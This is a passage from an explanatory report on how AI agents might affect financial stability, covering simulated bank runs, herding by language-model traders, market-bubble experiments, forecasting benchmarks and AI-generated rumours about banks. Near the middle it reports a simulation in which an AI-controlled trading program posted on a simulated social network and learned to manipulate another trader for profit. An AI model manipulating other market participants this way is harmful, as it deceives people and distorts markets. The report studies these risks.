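The 77 percent failure rate is not an estimate of how often real agents would cause a run. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose a bank near its tipping point, although with four of the models the bank still failed in 17 of 20 trials when its finances were better. They didn't run the same game with people. Their method may also have encouraged runs, because each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing and the computer used it to decide at random whether they withdrew. A depositor who reports only 5 percent in every round has a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at some point in the twelve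 rounds.

### Language models as traders

The evidence on trading is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat a classic experiment in which financial professionals traded after receiving a private signal and seeing what others did. According to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own signal in 61 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models ignored their own information and copied the crowd, a pattern called a cascade, in at most 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals.

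Real agents may still act alike. Hansen and Lee's experiment gave traders separate signals, whereas agents that run on one model and read the same news may all form the same opinion without copying each other. They also found that the models would herd when told to maximise profit and herding was profitable, as it is in a bank run. Nobody has yet tested whether agents herd more under stress.

Published opinions may also influence models more than other traders do. A study called Fin-Bias found that models copy analysts' ratings included in their instructions, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading. If so, an agent could ignore other traders and still follow a rating agency or a popular AI forecaster.

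Experiments with whole markets give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually traded close to an asset's true value and produced weaker bubbles than people do. But *Machine Spirits* (2026), which repeated a well-known forecasting experiment with six agents over fifty periods, found that behaviour differed widely between models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found familiar human biases in AI traders, but a closer link between their forecasts and their trades than people usually show. An agent that forecasts a crash is therefore more likely to sell than a person who expects one.

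*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation that closely resembles the business of activist short sellers. A trading program controlled a language model that posted messages on a simulated social network, where another trader followed the general mood. The program learned to manipulate that trader, and its own profit rose by about 50 percent. The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live markets.

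### How much people trust an AI's forecast

Readers have more reason to follow an AI if it forecasts as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a benchmark called ForecastBench to test how well people and language models predict future events. In October 2025, the best human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty. The institute projected that models would match the best human forecasters in about November 2026, and newer models may already have passed them.

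Such a record could lead people to trust an AI about bank runs without good reason, because most of the test's questions are about events that a forecast can hardly affect. Danielsson and Uthemann cite evidence that AI can predict financial crises well, but warn that this may not extend to crises unlike any before.

Naito and Shirado's results suggest that people don't yet trust an AI more than a human expert, but they may react to a rumour without knowing or caring whether an AI wrote it. In early 2025 the British research firm Say No to Disinfo and the communications company Fenimore Harper showed 500 bank customers false AI-generated stories suggesting that their money wasn't safe. About 34 percent said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent somewhat likely.

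If all of them did so at once, few banks could pay. But people often don't do what they tell a survey they will, and a customer who sees such a story in real life can check it against other news. British deposit insurance also covered up to £85,000 at the time, so most of these customers would have had little to lose by staying.
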